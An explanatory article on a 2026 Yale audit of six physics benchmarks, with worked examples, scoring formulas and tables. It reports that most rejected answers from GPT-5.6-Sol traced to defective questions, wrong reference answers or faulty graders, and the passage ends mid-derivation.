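# Why most AI "errors" on physics benchmarks were not physics errors: the 2026 Yale audit

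## How physics benchmarks score an AI model

A physics benchmark is a fixed set of physics questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a team led from Yale University, checked 250 benchmark questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had been marked wrong. It found that the model had made a mistake on only 12. It attributed 143 of the others to defective questions or wrong reference answers, and 95 to faulty grading. The team posted the preprint on 11 September 2026 and revised it on 20 October. The News International reported the finding on 16 October in *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026).

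The models are large language models, programs trained on enormous collections of writing to generate text. The questions are closed-ended, meaning each should have one definite final answer. The benchmark's makers supply this reference answer, and a grader compares the model's answer with it. Following one answer through this process shows how scoring can go wrong.

### From one answer to a score

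*PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Peking University, gives a sample question about three small balls of mass $m$. The balls hang one below another from a ceiling on three light strings, each of length $l$. A hammer hits the top ball sideways and gives it a speed $v_0$. The task is to find the tension in the middle string at that instant.

The model receives this as text, without the drawing that human readers of the paper see. It may write a long derivation, but it has to finish with a single formula, and the grader looks at nothing else. Here the physics is short. The top ball is starting to swing on a circle around its fixing point, so it accelerates upward at $v_0^2/l$. Relative to the top ball, the second ball is moving sideways at the same speed on a string of the same length, which adds another $v_0^2/l$. The third ball accelerates with the second. The middle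 string therefore has to hold up two balls and also accelerate both of them upward at $2v_0^2/l$:

$$T = 2mg + 2m\cdot\frac{2v_0^2}{l} = 2mg + \frac{4mv_0^2}{l}$$

This is the reference answer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered $2mg + 2mv_0^2/l$, which is the result of counting only one of the two accelerations. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a formula with no weight term.

PHYBench's grader is a program that follows fixed rules. Other benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare the two answers. Either kind should accept any equivalent form, such as $2m(g + 2v_0^2/l)$ in place of the formula above. The grader rejected the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and each counted as a zero in the accuracy figure. Qiu and colleagues also give partial credit, which was 47 and 13 points out of 100 for these two answers. The Yale team used only the yes-or-no decision, because partial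 credit can hide the rejection of a correct answer.

A later passage in the PHYBench paper mistakenly describes the formula as the tension in the top string. The top string also has to carry and accelerate the top ball, so its tension would be $3mg + 5mv_0^2/l$. The slip does no harm in a description, but if it had been in the question itself, every model that solved the problem correctly would have scored zero.

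A zero can mean that the model answered wrongly (a model error), that the grader failed to recognise a correct answer (a grader error), or that the question or its reference answer was defective (a benchmark error). Ansari and colleagues use these terms. An average score does not show which kind of error caused each zero.

### Averages over several attempts

A language model chooses its words partly at random, and the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Testers therefore put each question to the model several times. Suppose there are $N$ questions with $k$ attempts at each, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the grader accepts attempt $j$ at question $i$, and 0 if it does not. Two summaries are in common use:

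$$\text{mean@}k = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}$$

In words, mean@k is the average accuracy over all the attempts, and pass@k is the share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once. With three questions and four attempts at each, the record might look like this:

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Accepted |
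| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Question B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| Question C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 |

The grader accepted 5 of the 12 answers, so mean@4 is 41.7%. Two of the three questions have at least one accepted answer, so pass@4 is 66.7%.

Pass@k is never lower than mean@k, and extra attempts can't lower it. Ansari and colleagues consider mean@4 the better measure of how reliable a model is on a single attempt. That seems right, since someone who doesn't know the answer has no easy way to pick a correct attempt out of four.

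It matters which of the two a headline uses. The News International wrote that one model went from around 32% to 94.4% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. The 32% is a mean over five attempts and the 94.4% is a pass@4. The corresponding mean after correction was 87.5%, still a very large rise, and on 54 questions where the original score covered 70. (The article did warn that the question sets differ.)

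The gap between mean@4 and pass@4 also shows how concentrated a model's failures are. On 202 questions from HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol had a mean@4 of 47.3% and a pass@4 of 55.9% before any correction. If each attempt had independently had a 47.3% chance of success, pass@4 would have been about 92%. Instead, the grader rejected all four attempts on 89 questions and accepted about 85% of the attempts on the other 113. Questions beyond the model's ability could produce this pattern, but so could wrong reference answers, because the grader would reject the same correct answer every time.

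### The six benchmarks

Ansari and colleagues tested models on six benchmarks and left out all questions that depend on an image. Three of the benchmarks draw on existing exercises or problems that students proposed, and experts wrote new questions for the other three.

| Benchmark | Origin of the questions | Level | Size (questions scored before correction) | Grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
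| UGPhysics | Undergraduate exercise books | Undergraduate | 5,520 (100) | Fixed rules, then an LLM judge for answers that the rules reject |
| PHYBench | Exercises that physics students adapted | High school to Physics Olympiad | 500 (100) | Fixed rules |
| PRISM-Physics | Existing exercises and examinations | Advanced, in three grades of difficulty | 1,401 (100) | Fixed rules |
| HLE-Physics | New questions by academic experts | Graduate and specialist | 230 (202) | LLM judge |
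| CMT-Benchmark | New questions by condensed matter theorists | Advanced theory | 50 (50) | LLM judge, which the Yale team supplied because the makers' own code was unavailable |
| CritPt | New questions by physicists | Research, about doctoral level | 70 (70) | Automated grader with unpublished reference answers |

The 250 rejected questions come from the first four rows. The team reviewed CMT-Benchmark and CritPt differently and kept them out of that count.

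To build *UGPhysics*, Xin Xu, Qiyun Xu and colleagues (2025) converted Chinese exercise books to text with character-recognition software, corrected the result by hand, split multi-part problems into separate ones meant to stand alone, and translated everything into English. Any of these steps could drop a condition that was clear to a reader of the original book.

Qiu and colleagues call PHYBench's 500 problems original, but they also say that 178 students adapted them from exercises meant for human learners, some of them public. The makers chose problems that are hard to find with a direct internet search. The Yale team grouped PHYBench with the exercise-based benchmarks because it is similarly difficult. PRISM-Physics includes a method for scoring both the steps of a solution and its result, but the team used only the result scoring.

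HLE-Physics consists of multiple-choice and short-answer questions. CMT-Benchmark covers only condensed matter theory, the study of how very many interacting particles behave in solids and liquids. Its answers include algebraic expressions and expressions in quantum operators, where the order of the factors changes the meaning.

CritPt is the most ambitious of the six. According to The Decoder, more than 50 physicists built it, to find out whether models can handle unpublished research problems at the level of a doctoral student. The answers are things like arrays of numbers, symbolic expressions and short Python programs, which are hard to hit by guessing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports an average of more than 40 hours of expert review per challenge. (It counts 71 challenges. The leaderboard scores that the Yale team used cover 70.)

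Any defects left in these benchmarks seem to have survived careful checking. PHYBench, for example, had 81 students try its questions, including 50 gold medalists from the Chinese Physics Olympiad, and kept only 500 of the 757 that had passed an earlier review.

### Contamination, and what secrecy costs

The split between old exercises and new questions matters because of training-data contamination, which occurs when the text a model learned from includes a benchmark's questions or answers. Kagan-Kans (2026) explains in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that if people have discussed a physics problem online, a model has probably been trained on it and may have memorized the answer. A correct answer is then weak evidence that the model can do the physics.

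Contamination makes a score too high, while wrong reference answers and overly strict graders mostly make it too low, and a single benchmark can have both kinds of problem. Xu and colleagues checked several models for leaked questions. Ansari and colleagues rest their main argument on the three expert-written benchmarks, where they presume the risk of contamination is lower but do not claim to have measured it.

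CritPt guards against contamination by keeping its reference answers secret, so that models cannot memorise them. But this also prevents outsiders, the people most likely to notice a wrong answer, from checking them. The Yale team had no access to the official answers, and the scoring service gives only a total, without showing which answers it accepted. The team had a similar but smaller problem with PHYBench, which has published reference answers for only 100 of its 500 questions. The team asked for the rest but did not get them, so the audit covers only those 100.

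### The scores that prompted the audit

Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, hosts the public leaderboard for CritPt. The Decoder reported early results in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, at 9.1%. GPT-5.6-Sol later scored 32.3%, or 113 accepted answers in 350 attempts. The Yale team measured the same model at 47.3% on HLE-Physics. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 28.6% on CritPt and 47.0% on HLE-Physics, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.7% and 41.0%.

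Taken at face value, the benchmark scores meant that models already helping to settle open problems in mathematics were getting about half of graduate-level physics wrong. Sous (2026), one of the Yale physicists, grants in *Is Physics Dead?* that this was believable. He says the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculation is worth doing. His example is Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 explained the fractional quantum Hall effect, a collective behaviour of electrons, by guessing the right mathematical form for a state that nobody could have computed directly. A model might be excellent at calculation and still have no talent for that. Ansari and colleagues likewise accept that success in mathematics does not rule out a real weakness in physics, which also requires building models and choosing assumptions.

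Working physicists, though, were reporting a good deal of help from AI. Lee (2026), in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*, describes how Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi of La Sapienza University in Rome gave Anthropic's Claude a problem about jamming that had them stuck. Jamming is the sudden change of some disordered systems to a rigid state. Claude's proof reportedly had many errors, but its approach was a step in the right direction, and the two physicists followed it to a surprisingly simple solution.

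Stories like this one are not enough to overturn a test score, because people report successes more often than failures, and because a benchmark doesn't measure how well a model works with an expert who can spot and repair its bad steps. Sous himself describes models that drift during a project, forget established results and struggle to find the next meaningful step. But the stories did give the Yale team a reason to look at the tests.

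The uncorrected scores are also hard to reconcile. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83.0% on the undergraduate problems of UGPhysics and 61.0% on the advanced theory of CMT-Benchmark, but only 13.0% on PRISM-Physics, whose questions come from existing exercises and examinations. It had software tools for CMT-Benchmark and none for PRISM-Physics, which may explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. On the 100 PHYBench questions, it scored 26.5%. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues reported 36.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full benchmark and an average of 61.9% for the students who tried the questions. The question sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but a newer and much stronger model should not score lower.

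Models newer than the three in the study have come out, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) tested that model on unpublished theory problems in October. Sous wrote in mid-September that GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6-Sol on CritPt.

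## How the 250 cases were collected and judged

All 250 cases came from one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, on four of the audit's six benchmarks. Each case is a question, and on HLE-Physics and PHYBench the grader had rejected five answers to it. Physics PhD students judged the cases, with faculty members as advisers. The News International reported the numbers correctly but described the audit more broadly, as physicists going through 250 answers that "AI models" got wrong in a re-grading of six tests.

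OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, lists Sol as the flagship of three models, above the cheaper Terra and Luna. The Yale team ran Sol at High reasoning effort, which makes the model work longer before it answers. The team also scored Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all six benchmarks, but the 250 cases include none of their answers. Part of the result should carry over to other models, since a wrong reference answer is wrong for every model, but a weaker model would probably have made more mistakes of its own.

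### The audit runs

The scores in the previous section come from runs in which the model attempted every question several times. For the expert review, Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol on the four benchmarks again rather than reuse those answers, and collected the questions on which the original grader rejected every attempt. Expert time was scarce, and this rule kept the number of cases down.

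The team used all 202 text-only questions from HLE-Physics and the 100 PHYBench questions with published reference answers. From PRISM-Physics, it removed 549 questions that depend on an image and 19 with formatting or loading faults, then drew 100 at random from the remaining 833. It also drew 100 at random from UGPhysics.

| Benchmark | Questions | Attempts allowed | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
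| HLE-Physics | 202 | Up to 5, with software tools on the fifth | 104 | 98 |
| PHYBench | 100 | Up to 5, without tools | 44 | 56 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 1 | 26 | 74 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 1 | 78 | 22 |
| Total | 502 | | 252 | 250 |

On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the model had up to five attempts at each question, and the run moved on once the grader accepted an answer. A question the model sometimes gets right would usually pass, so the reviewers saw few of its occasional mistakes on these benchmarks. Where the model had only one attempt, any mistake went to the reviewers.

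The 250 questions had 866 rejected answers, five for each of the 154 questions from HLE-Physics and PHYBench and one for each of the other 96. The team kept one answer per question for review. For PHYBench, it kept the attempt with the highest partial-credit score, the one whose formula looked most like the reference answer.

The audit runs do not match the scored runs, and two of the differences are unexpected. One is on HLE-Physics, where the grader rejected all four scored attempts at 89 questions but all five audit attempts at 98, although an extra attempt should leave fewer failures. This is probably because the model had tools on every scored attempt but only on the fifth audit attempt.

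On PRISM-Physics the gap is reversed. The single audit attempt produced 26 accepted answers, while the scored runs averaged 13 per attempt on the same 100 questions. Even across four scored attempts, the model got an accepted answer on only 24 questions. This difference is hard to attribute to chance, and fewer attempts cannot explain more successes, so some other setting probably differed.

Ansari and colleagues warn that the published scores cannot be reconstructed from the audit counts. So it would be a mistake to calculate a "true" HLE-Physics score by taking the 47.3% and assuming that 8 in 98 of the failures were the model's fault. The corrected scores come from new runs on the retained questions.

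### Three labels and a fixed order

Every case received exactly one label, and the reviewers had to settle the state of the question before they judged the model.

They first checked whether the question was sound. A question was defective if its conditions contradicted each other, if it was ambiguous, or if it left out an assumption that a solver needed to reach the intended answer and could not infer unambiguously from the text. The three-ball problem from PHYBench, for example, does not need to state that gravity pulls downward, but it would have no single answer if it left out which ball the hammer hits.

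The reviewers also checked the reference answer. If either the question or the reference answer was defective, they classified the case as a benchmark error. Otherwise they checked whether the model's answer was right, accepting equivalent formulas and any convention consistent with the question. They classified the case as a grader error if the answer was right and a model error if it was wrong.

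Under this rule of precedence, a defective question is always a benchmark error, whatever the model answered. The three-ball problem shows the effect. Suppose the question had asked about the top string by mistake, where the tension is $3mg + 5mv_0^2/l$, and the makers had kept the middle string's $2mg + 4mv_0^2/l$ as the reference answer. The possible outcomes are then:

| String named in the question | Model's answer | Is the answer right? | Grader's decision | Label |
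| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle | $2m(g + 2v_0^2/l)$ | Yes | Rejected | Grader error |
| Middle | $2mg + 2mv_0^2/l$ | No | Rejected | Model error |
| Top | $3mg + 5mv_0^2/l$ | Yes | Rejected | Benchmark error |
| Top | $2mg + 2mv_0^2/l$ | No | Rejected | Benchmark error |
| Top | $2mg + 4mv_0^2/l$ | No | Accepted | None, because reviewers never see it |

A benchmark error therefore does not show whether the model was right. The model may have solved the problem the makers intended, pointed out that the question had no answer, or made its own mistake on a defective question.

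This rule is sensible for an audit of a test, because a question without a correct reference answer can't measure anyone's ability. But it means that the 12 cases include only wrong answers to sound questions, and the number of wrong answers among all 250 cases could be higher. The reviewers established that the model was right in the 95 cases they labeled as grader errors, but not in the remaining 143.

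### The reviewers and what they saw

The protocol for the 250 cases names only physics PhD students as reviewers. Faculty members helped review the research-level benchmarks, and Sous's post about the study refers to the project as a whole when it thanks both the Yale physics faculty and graduate researchers for carrying out the audits. The preprint credits 12 physics advisers, who discussed the physics in their own areas, endorsed graduate students as auditors and advised on the audits. It also credits 39 data auditors across all six benchmarks, including five of the advisers.

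Each student chose an area of expertise and received questions they had not already reviewed. The team asked each student for 30 reviews and allowed up to 15 skips for questions outside their expertise. How well reviewers were matched to questions therefore depended largely on the students' own judgment of what they knew. That seems adequate for undergraduate exercises, but it requires more of the students on HLE-Physics, where specialists wrote the questions.

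For every case, the student saw the question, the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI model. The preliminary review is the part of the procedure most open to doubt. A language model can quickly check the algebra or derive the answer another way, which helps a student with 30 unfamiliar problems to judge. But reading a verdict tends to sway people towards it, so two reviewers who have read the same verdict are not fully independent. A persuasive derivation in the model's response could have a similar effect.

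On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the team guarded against this kind of influence by asking reviewers to outline their own approach before they read the reference solution. The protocol for the 250 cases has no such step. Measuring how much the AI review affected the judgments would require giving a sample of the cases to physicists who had not seen the AI review.

Two students reviewed each of 196 questions, and one student reviewed each of the other 54 because the team was short of people. This produced 446 annotations, where an annotation is one reviewer's label for one question. The two labels conflicted on 56 questions, and a third review decided between them. The 446 doesn't seem to include these third reviews, since the initial reviews already add up to that number. About 15 students could have produced the 446 annotations if each had done the full 30 reviews.

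The AI Initiatives of Yale's provost's office and a gift from Jump Trading Group, a financial trading firm, funded the project. Lucas Baker of Jump was one of the three advisers who designed and guided it, and Mark Jabbour, also of Jump, was on the core team of four that carried it out. The authors write that their conclusions do not reflect Jump's views. No author lists an affiliation with a company that makes any of the tested models. The two Yale researchers who led the project with Baker had earlier helped build another physics benchmark, which is not one of the six.

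### The result by benchmark

After the third reviews, the 250 cases divided as follows:

| Benchmark | Rejected questions | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 (87.8%) | 4 (4.1%) | 8 (8.2%) |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 (23.2%) | 40 (71.4%) | 3 (5.4%) |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 (35.1%) | 48 (64.9%) | 0 (0.0%) |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 (81.8%) | 3 (13.6%) | 1 (4.5%) |
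| Total | 250 | 143 (57.2%) | 95 (38.0%) | 12 (4.8%) |

The causes of rejection varied by benchmark, so the totals in the bottom row do not describe any one benchmark well. On HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, more than four in five rejections came from a defective question or reference answer. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use graders with fixed rules, most of the rejected answers were correct answers to sound questions. A better grader would have prevented most of the rejections on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, but very few on HLE-Physics.

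The overall split also depends on how many questions the team took from each benchmark. HLE-Physics supplied 202 questions and the others 100 each. If the team had used only 100 from HLE-Physics and found errors at the same rates, there would have been about 200 rejections, with roughly 50% benchmark errors, 46% grader errors and 4% model errors. The small share of model errors would have stayed nearly the same, so it is a more robust finding than the 57-to-38 split between benchmark and grader errors, which would have changed quite a lot.

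Eight of the 12 model errors come from HLE-Physics, which has the most cases and the highest rate of model errors among them. Its questions are graduate-level and specialist, so this is where one would expect a strong model to fail. Even there, the grader rejected about 12 answers for every one that the reviewers counted against the model. On PHYBench the ratio was nearly 19 to one. Outside HLE-Physics, the reviewers blamed the model for 4 of 152 rejections.

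The grader accepted 26 of the model's answers to the 100 PRISM-Physics questions. Among the other 74, the reviewers found no model errors, meaning wrong answers to sound questions, which is surprising because the model had only one attempt at each question.

These counts are from the October revision of the preprint. The News International had printed the main result, with the figures 250 and 12, four days earlier. Ansari and colleagues list a public GitHub repository for their data and code.

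### Why the preprint also has 19 model errors in 308 cases

Anyone who looks up the study may come across a different total. In one chart, Ansari and colleagues combine all six benchmarks, which gives 19 model errors in 308 cases, or 6.2%. It is the same 250 cases with CMT-Benchmark and CritPt added:

| | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four benchmarks with audit runs | 143 | 95 | 12 | 250 |
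| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Not known | 2 | 32 |
| CritPt | 21 | Not known | 5 | 26 |
| All six | 194 | 95 | 19 | 308 |

For the cases added from CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, reviewers examined every question in the selected set, whether or not a grader had rejected the model's answer. The 51 benchmark errors they found are defective questions, and the model may have received credit on some of them. In the original 250 cases, every benchmark error involved an answer that a grader had rejected.

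The team could not count grader errors on either benchmark because it did not have the original grading decisions for each question. On CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol also ran at Max reasoning effort, which was higher than in the audit runs.

Leaving out grader errors makes the total too small and so overstates the model's share, while counting defective questions on which the model lost no points makes the total too large and understates it. Nobody can say which effect is bigger, so the 6.2% is not the rate at which rejections turn out to be the model's fault. For the 250 cases, that rate is 4.8% under the reviewers' labels. Ansari and colleagues use the 250 cases in their discussion of the results.

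## Correct answers that were marked wrong

Of the 95 grader errors, 88 came from PRISM-Physics and PHYBench, whose graders follow fixed rules. The other seven came from HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, which use an LLM judge, either alone or as a second opinion.

The graders had different numbers of correct answers to deal with, so the rate matters as well as the count. If every answer they accepted in the audit runs was correct, the rates are:

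| Benchmark | Correct and accepted | Correct but rejected | Share of correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 65% |
| PHYBench | 44 | 40 | 48% |
| UGPhysics | 78 | 3 | 4% |
| HLE-Physics | 104 | 4 | 4% |

These figures are rough because the reviewers did not check the accepted answers, and because the PHYBench and HLE-Physics figures count questions that allowed up to five attempts each. But PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics both allowed a single attempt, and the difference between them is the widest in the table.

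### PHYBench: formulas as trees

PHYBench grades answers with a method called Expression Edit Distance. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, the program first takes the formula from the box where the model must put its final answer. It strips out formatting commands and converts the formula from LaTeX, the typesetting language models use for mathematics, into a form that the algebra software SymPy can handle. SymPy simplifies the model's formula and the reference answer, treating every symbol as a positive number, and then tests whether they are equal using algebra and numerical checks. If they are, the answer scores 100.

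If they are not, the program represents each formula as a tree, in which every number, variable and operation is a node. It finds the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one tree into the other, and divides this by the size of the reference tree:

$$r = \frac{\text{edit distance between the trees}}{\text{nodes in the reference tree}} \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \begin{cases} 100 & r = 0 \\ 60 - 100r & 0 < r < 0.6 \\ 0 & r \ge 0.6 \end{cases}$$

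In the three-ball problem, the reference answer, $2mg + 4mv_0^2/l$, simplifies to $2m(gl + 2v_0^2)/l$. Its expression tree has 15 nodes (three multiplications, one addition, two powers, and nine numbers and variables). DeepSeek-R1's wrong answer simplifies to $2m(gl + v_0^2)/l$, which lacks one factor of 2 and the multiplication that attaches it. Two edits in 15 nodes give $r = 0.133$ and a score of 46.7. GPT-4o's answer, $mv_0^2/(2l)$, is seven edits away and scores 13.3. Both results agree with the published scores of 47 and 13.

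The score also reduces the penalty for inserting or deleting a large branch, because forgetting one physical effect can remove an entire term. A branch of $x$ nodes counts as $0.6(x-5)+5$ edits instead of $x$ if it has more than five nodes. On the project's website, Qiu and colleagues interpret scores between 30 and 60 as errors in a coefficient and scores below 30 as errors in the structure of the formula.

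A correct answer should score 100 at the equality test, so this partial credit should not affect it. Ansari and colleagues give an example of a correct answer that scored lower. In the problem, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top. Each ball has weight $P$, and the task is to find the tension $T$ in the rope.

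The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the line from the top centre to each lower one makes an angle $\theta$ with the vertical, where $\cos\theta = \sqrt{2/3}$ and $\sin\theta = 1/\sqrt{3}$. Three contact forces $N$ support the top ball, so $3N\cos\theta = P$ and $N = P/\sqrt{6}$. Each of these forces pushes a lower ball outward with $N\sin\theta = P/(3\sqrt{2})$. The rope leaves each ball in two directions 60 degrees apart and therefore pulls it inward with $2T\cos 30^\circ = \sqrt{3}\,T$. If the rope was not already tight before the fourth ball was added, these balance when

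$$T = \frac{P}{3\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{3}} = \frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}$$

The model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. The reference answer is $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same fraction with its top and bottom multiplied by $\sqrt{6}$. The grading program gave the model's answer a 0, a lower score than it gave GPT-4o for a formula that left out gravity. The team kept the highest-scoring of the five attempts at each PHYBench question for review, so the other four attempts must have scored 0 as well.

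The cause is unknown. Simplification should easily handle a square root in the denominator. However, the published method gives a score of 0 if any error occurs while the program is formatting, converting or comparing the formulas, so even a correct formula can score 0. Qiu and colleagues attribute such errors to the model's formatting and report that they are especially common with distilled models, which learn from the output of larger ones. Neither they nor the Yale team shows that this rule was responsible in the rope case.

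Qiu and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in MATH-500, another group's benchmark of mathematics questions. Scores were sensitive to details such as whether a model included units. After the team corrected the answer formats, models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 scored 100%.

A grader like this can also distort comparisons between models, because some may write formulas in ways that it handles better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.6-Sol on the 100 PHYBench questions under the original grader, but the two were almost level after the audit's corrections.

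### PRISM-Physics: solving both equations

The grader in *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares whole equations, which is harder than comparing the expressions on one side of an equals sign. It does this in two stages.

The first stage replaces constants and given values so that both equations use the same symbols. For example, the electric force between two charges can be written as $kQq/r^2$ or as $Qq/(4\pi\varepsilon_0 r^2)$. The program can match the two only after substituting $k = 1/(4\pi\varepsilon_0)$. This stage also puts units into a standard form.

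In the second stage, the program picks one variable at random, gives all the others random values between 2 and 20, and solves both equations for the one it picked. If the solutions agree to within about one part in a million, the equations pass that trial. The program runs up to 40 trials and accepts the equations as equivalent only if at least ten trials produce solutions and none of them disagree.

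Using only positive values avoids some false rejections. Kepler's third law can be written with $\sqrt{a^3/GM}$ or with $a\sqrt{a/GM}$, and the two are equal only if the orbit's size $a$ is positive. Repeating the trials guards against false acceptances. Zhao and colleagues consider two formulas that differ only in the coefficient of a term about a hundred million times smaller than the rest. A single trial would miss the difference about half the time, depending on which variable the program solved for. All ten of ten trials would miss it about once in a thousand times.

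The method checks carefully for wrong answers, but it also marks two equations as inequivalent if neither gives a solution in more than 30 of the 40 trials, even though it has found no disagreement between them. Like PHYBench's rule about errors, this counts a technical failure against the model.

Zhao and colleagues list three kinds of answer that their grader handles badly. Some formulas are equivalent only in the context of the problem, such as integrals written with different variables. Answers in words are outside the grader's scope. It can also misread some LaTeX, including integrals and the notation for vectors and tensors. The team left building a grader that takes context into account to future work.

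They also tested the method against human graders. Two experts scored DeepSeek-V3's solutions to 70 problems, and a third settled large differences. The program's scores had a rank correlation of 0.346 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.294 for an LLM judge. Neither is high, since 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and 0 would be none. The comparison also favoured the program, which could give partial credit for steps while the LLM judge could give only 0 or 1. The test covered complete solutions, so it does not show how reliably the program decides whether a final answer is correct, which is what the Yale team used it for.

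The audit's example from this benchmark is a four-part problem about a diver who falls 10 metres into water. Under water, buoyancy cancels the diver's weight, and the only remaining force is a drag of $b$ times the square of the speed. The answers to compare were:

| Part | GPT-5.6-Sol | Reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed at the surface and time in the air | $V_0 = 14$ m/s, $T \approx 1.43$ s | $V_0 = 14$ m/s, $T = 1.43$ s |
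| Equation of motion under water | $m\,\dfrac{dV}{dt} = -bV^2$ | $m\,\dfrac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -b\left(\dfrac{dx}{dt}\right)^2$ |
| Speed at depth $x$ | $V_0e^{-bx/m}$ | $V_0e^{-\frac{b}{m}x}$ |
| Depth at which the speed is $V_0/10$ | $x \approx 5.76$ m | $x = \frac{5}{2}\ln 10$ m $= 5.76$ m |
| Depth after time $t$ | $\dfrac{m}{b}\ln\left(1+\dfrac{bV_0}{m}t\right)$ | $\dfrac{m}{b}\ln\left(1+\dfrac{bV_0t}{m}\right)$ |

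The reviewer wrote that the two responses were identical, and apart from notation they are. Only the difference in the equation of motion requires any physics, because the reader has to know that the speed $V$ is the rate of change of the depth $x$. That resembles the first weakness on Zhao and colleagues' list, but nothing published shows which line caused the rejection.

### Graders that use a language model

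*UGPhysics* applies different rules to each type of answer before using an LLM judge. For true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, the program puts both answers into the same format and compares them. For numbers, it converts both to scientific notation and compares only the leading part, with some tolerance for rounding. For expressions and equations, it removes the physical constants before comparing. For intervals, it compares the endpoints.

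The judge checks rejected answers a second time, so a correct answer that was first marked wrong can still be accepted. Ansari and colleagues replaced the original judge, GPT-4o, with a newer model to recognise equivalent answers more reliably.

The rules can also mark wrong answers correct, and the second look doesn't catch these because they never reach the judge. Ignoring the power of ten allows for answers in different units, but it also means that $3.0\times10^5$ matches $3.0\times10^8$ even when the units are the same. A model could therefore get full credit for a result that is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Similarly, removing constants could let through a formula that leaves one out by mistake.

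One of the four grader errors on HLE-Physics involves a freely jointed chain, a simple model of a polymer in which $n$ point masses are linked by rigid, massless struts of length $\ell$. The chain has many more crumpled arrangements than stretched ones, so its thermal motion exerts a force that pulls the ends together. According to the question, when the chain is in contact with a heat reservoir and the distance $x$ between its ends is small and changes slowly, this force is proportional to the temperature and to $x$. The solver must find the force law for a thermally isolated chain in terms of its kinetic energy at zero extension, $E(0)$.

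An isolated chain warms up slightly as someone stretches it, because the work goes into its kinetic energy $E$. For large $n$, the attractive force is $3Ex/(n^2\ell^2)$, and since this is also the rate at which $E$ grows with $x$, the energy is $E(0)\exp\left(3x^2/2n^2\ell^2\right)$. The reference answer was $F_{\text{ref}} = 3E(0)x/(n\ell)^2$, with the energy fixed at its starting value. The model's answer included the warming. In terms of $F_{\text{ref}}$, it was:

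$$F = -F_{\text{ref}}\,e^{3x^2/(2n^2\ell^2)} \qquad\text{and, for very small } x,\qquad F \simeq -F_{\text{ref}}$$

The model's second formula has the same magnitude as the reference answer but the opposite sign. The reviewer counted the two answers as the same once the limit is taken, and noted that the sign depends on convention.

This is the only one of the three examples open to dispute. The rope and diver answers equal their reference answers as they stand. Here the model first gave a formula that differs from the reference answer at every extension except zero, and the question mentions small $x$ only when it describes the chain in contact with a reservoir. A strict grader could reasonably call the two force laws different.

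The physics supports the reviewer, though. The linear force law that both answers start from holds only when $x$ is much smaller than the chain's full length, $n\ell$. In that range the exponential changes the force very little, by about 1.5% when $x$ is a tenth of the full length. The sign is not a strong objection either, since the model stated that the force points toward the other end.

### The opposite risk

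Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work on mathematics which found that fixed rules reject correct answers. *From accuracy to robustness* (Huang et al., 2026) documented that widely used graders reject a substantial number of equivalent answers. *Rethinking math reasoning evaluation* (Yosef et al., 2026) identified errors in how symbolic graders handle units and different ways of writing numbers.

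The Yale team used one LLM judge to calculate the corrected scores for all six benchmarks. The team put the questions and reference answers into a shared format and adapted the judge's instructions for comparing answers from the Humanity's Last Exam judge prompt. The judge ran at High reasoning effort unless otherwise stated.

The rule-based benchmarks were deliberately built without LLM judges. Zhao and colleagues warn that such judges hallucinate, react to small changes in the prompt and grade inconsistently, and Qiu and colleagues mention bias and instability. A judge flexible enough to recognize that two formulas are equivalent may also accept one that is wrong. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that even models trained specifically to check answers make errors, but they do not report how often their own judge accepts a wrong answer.

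How much this matters depends on the model being tested. Let $a$ be the share of its answers that are really correct, $\beta$ the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and $\alpha$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured score is then

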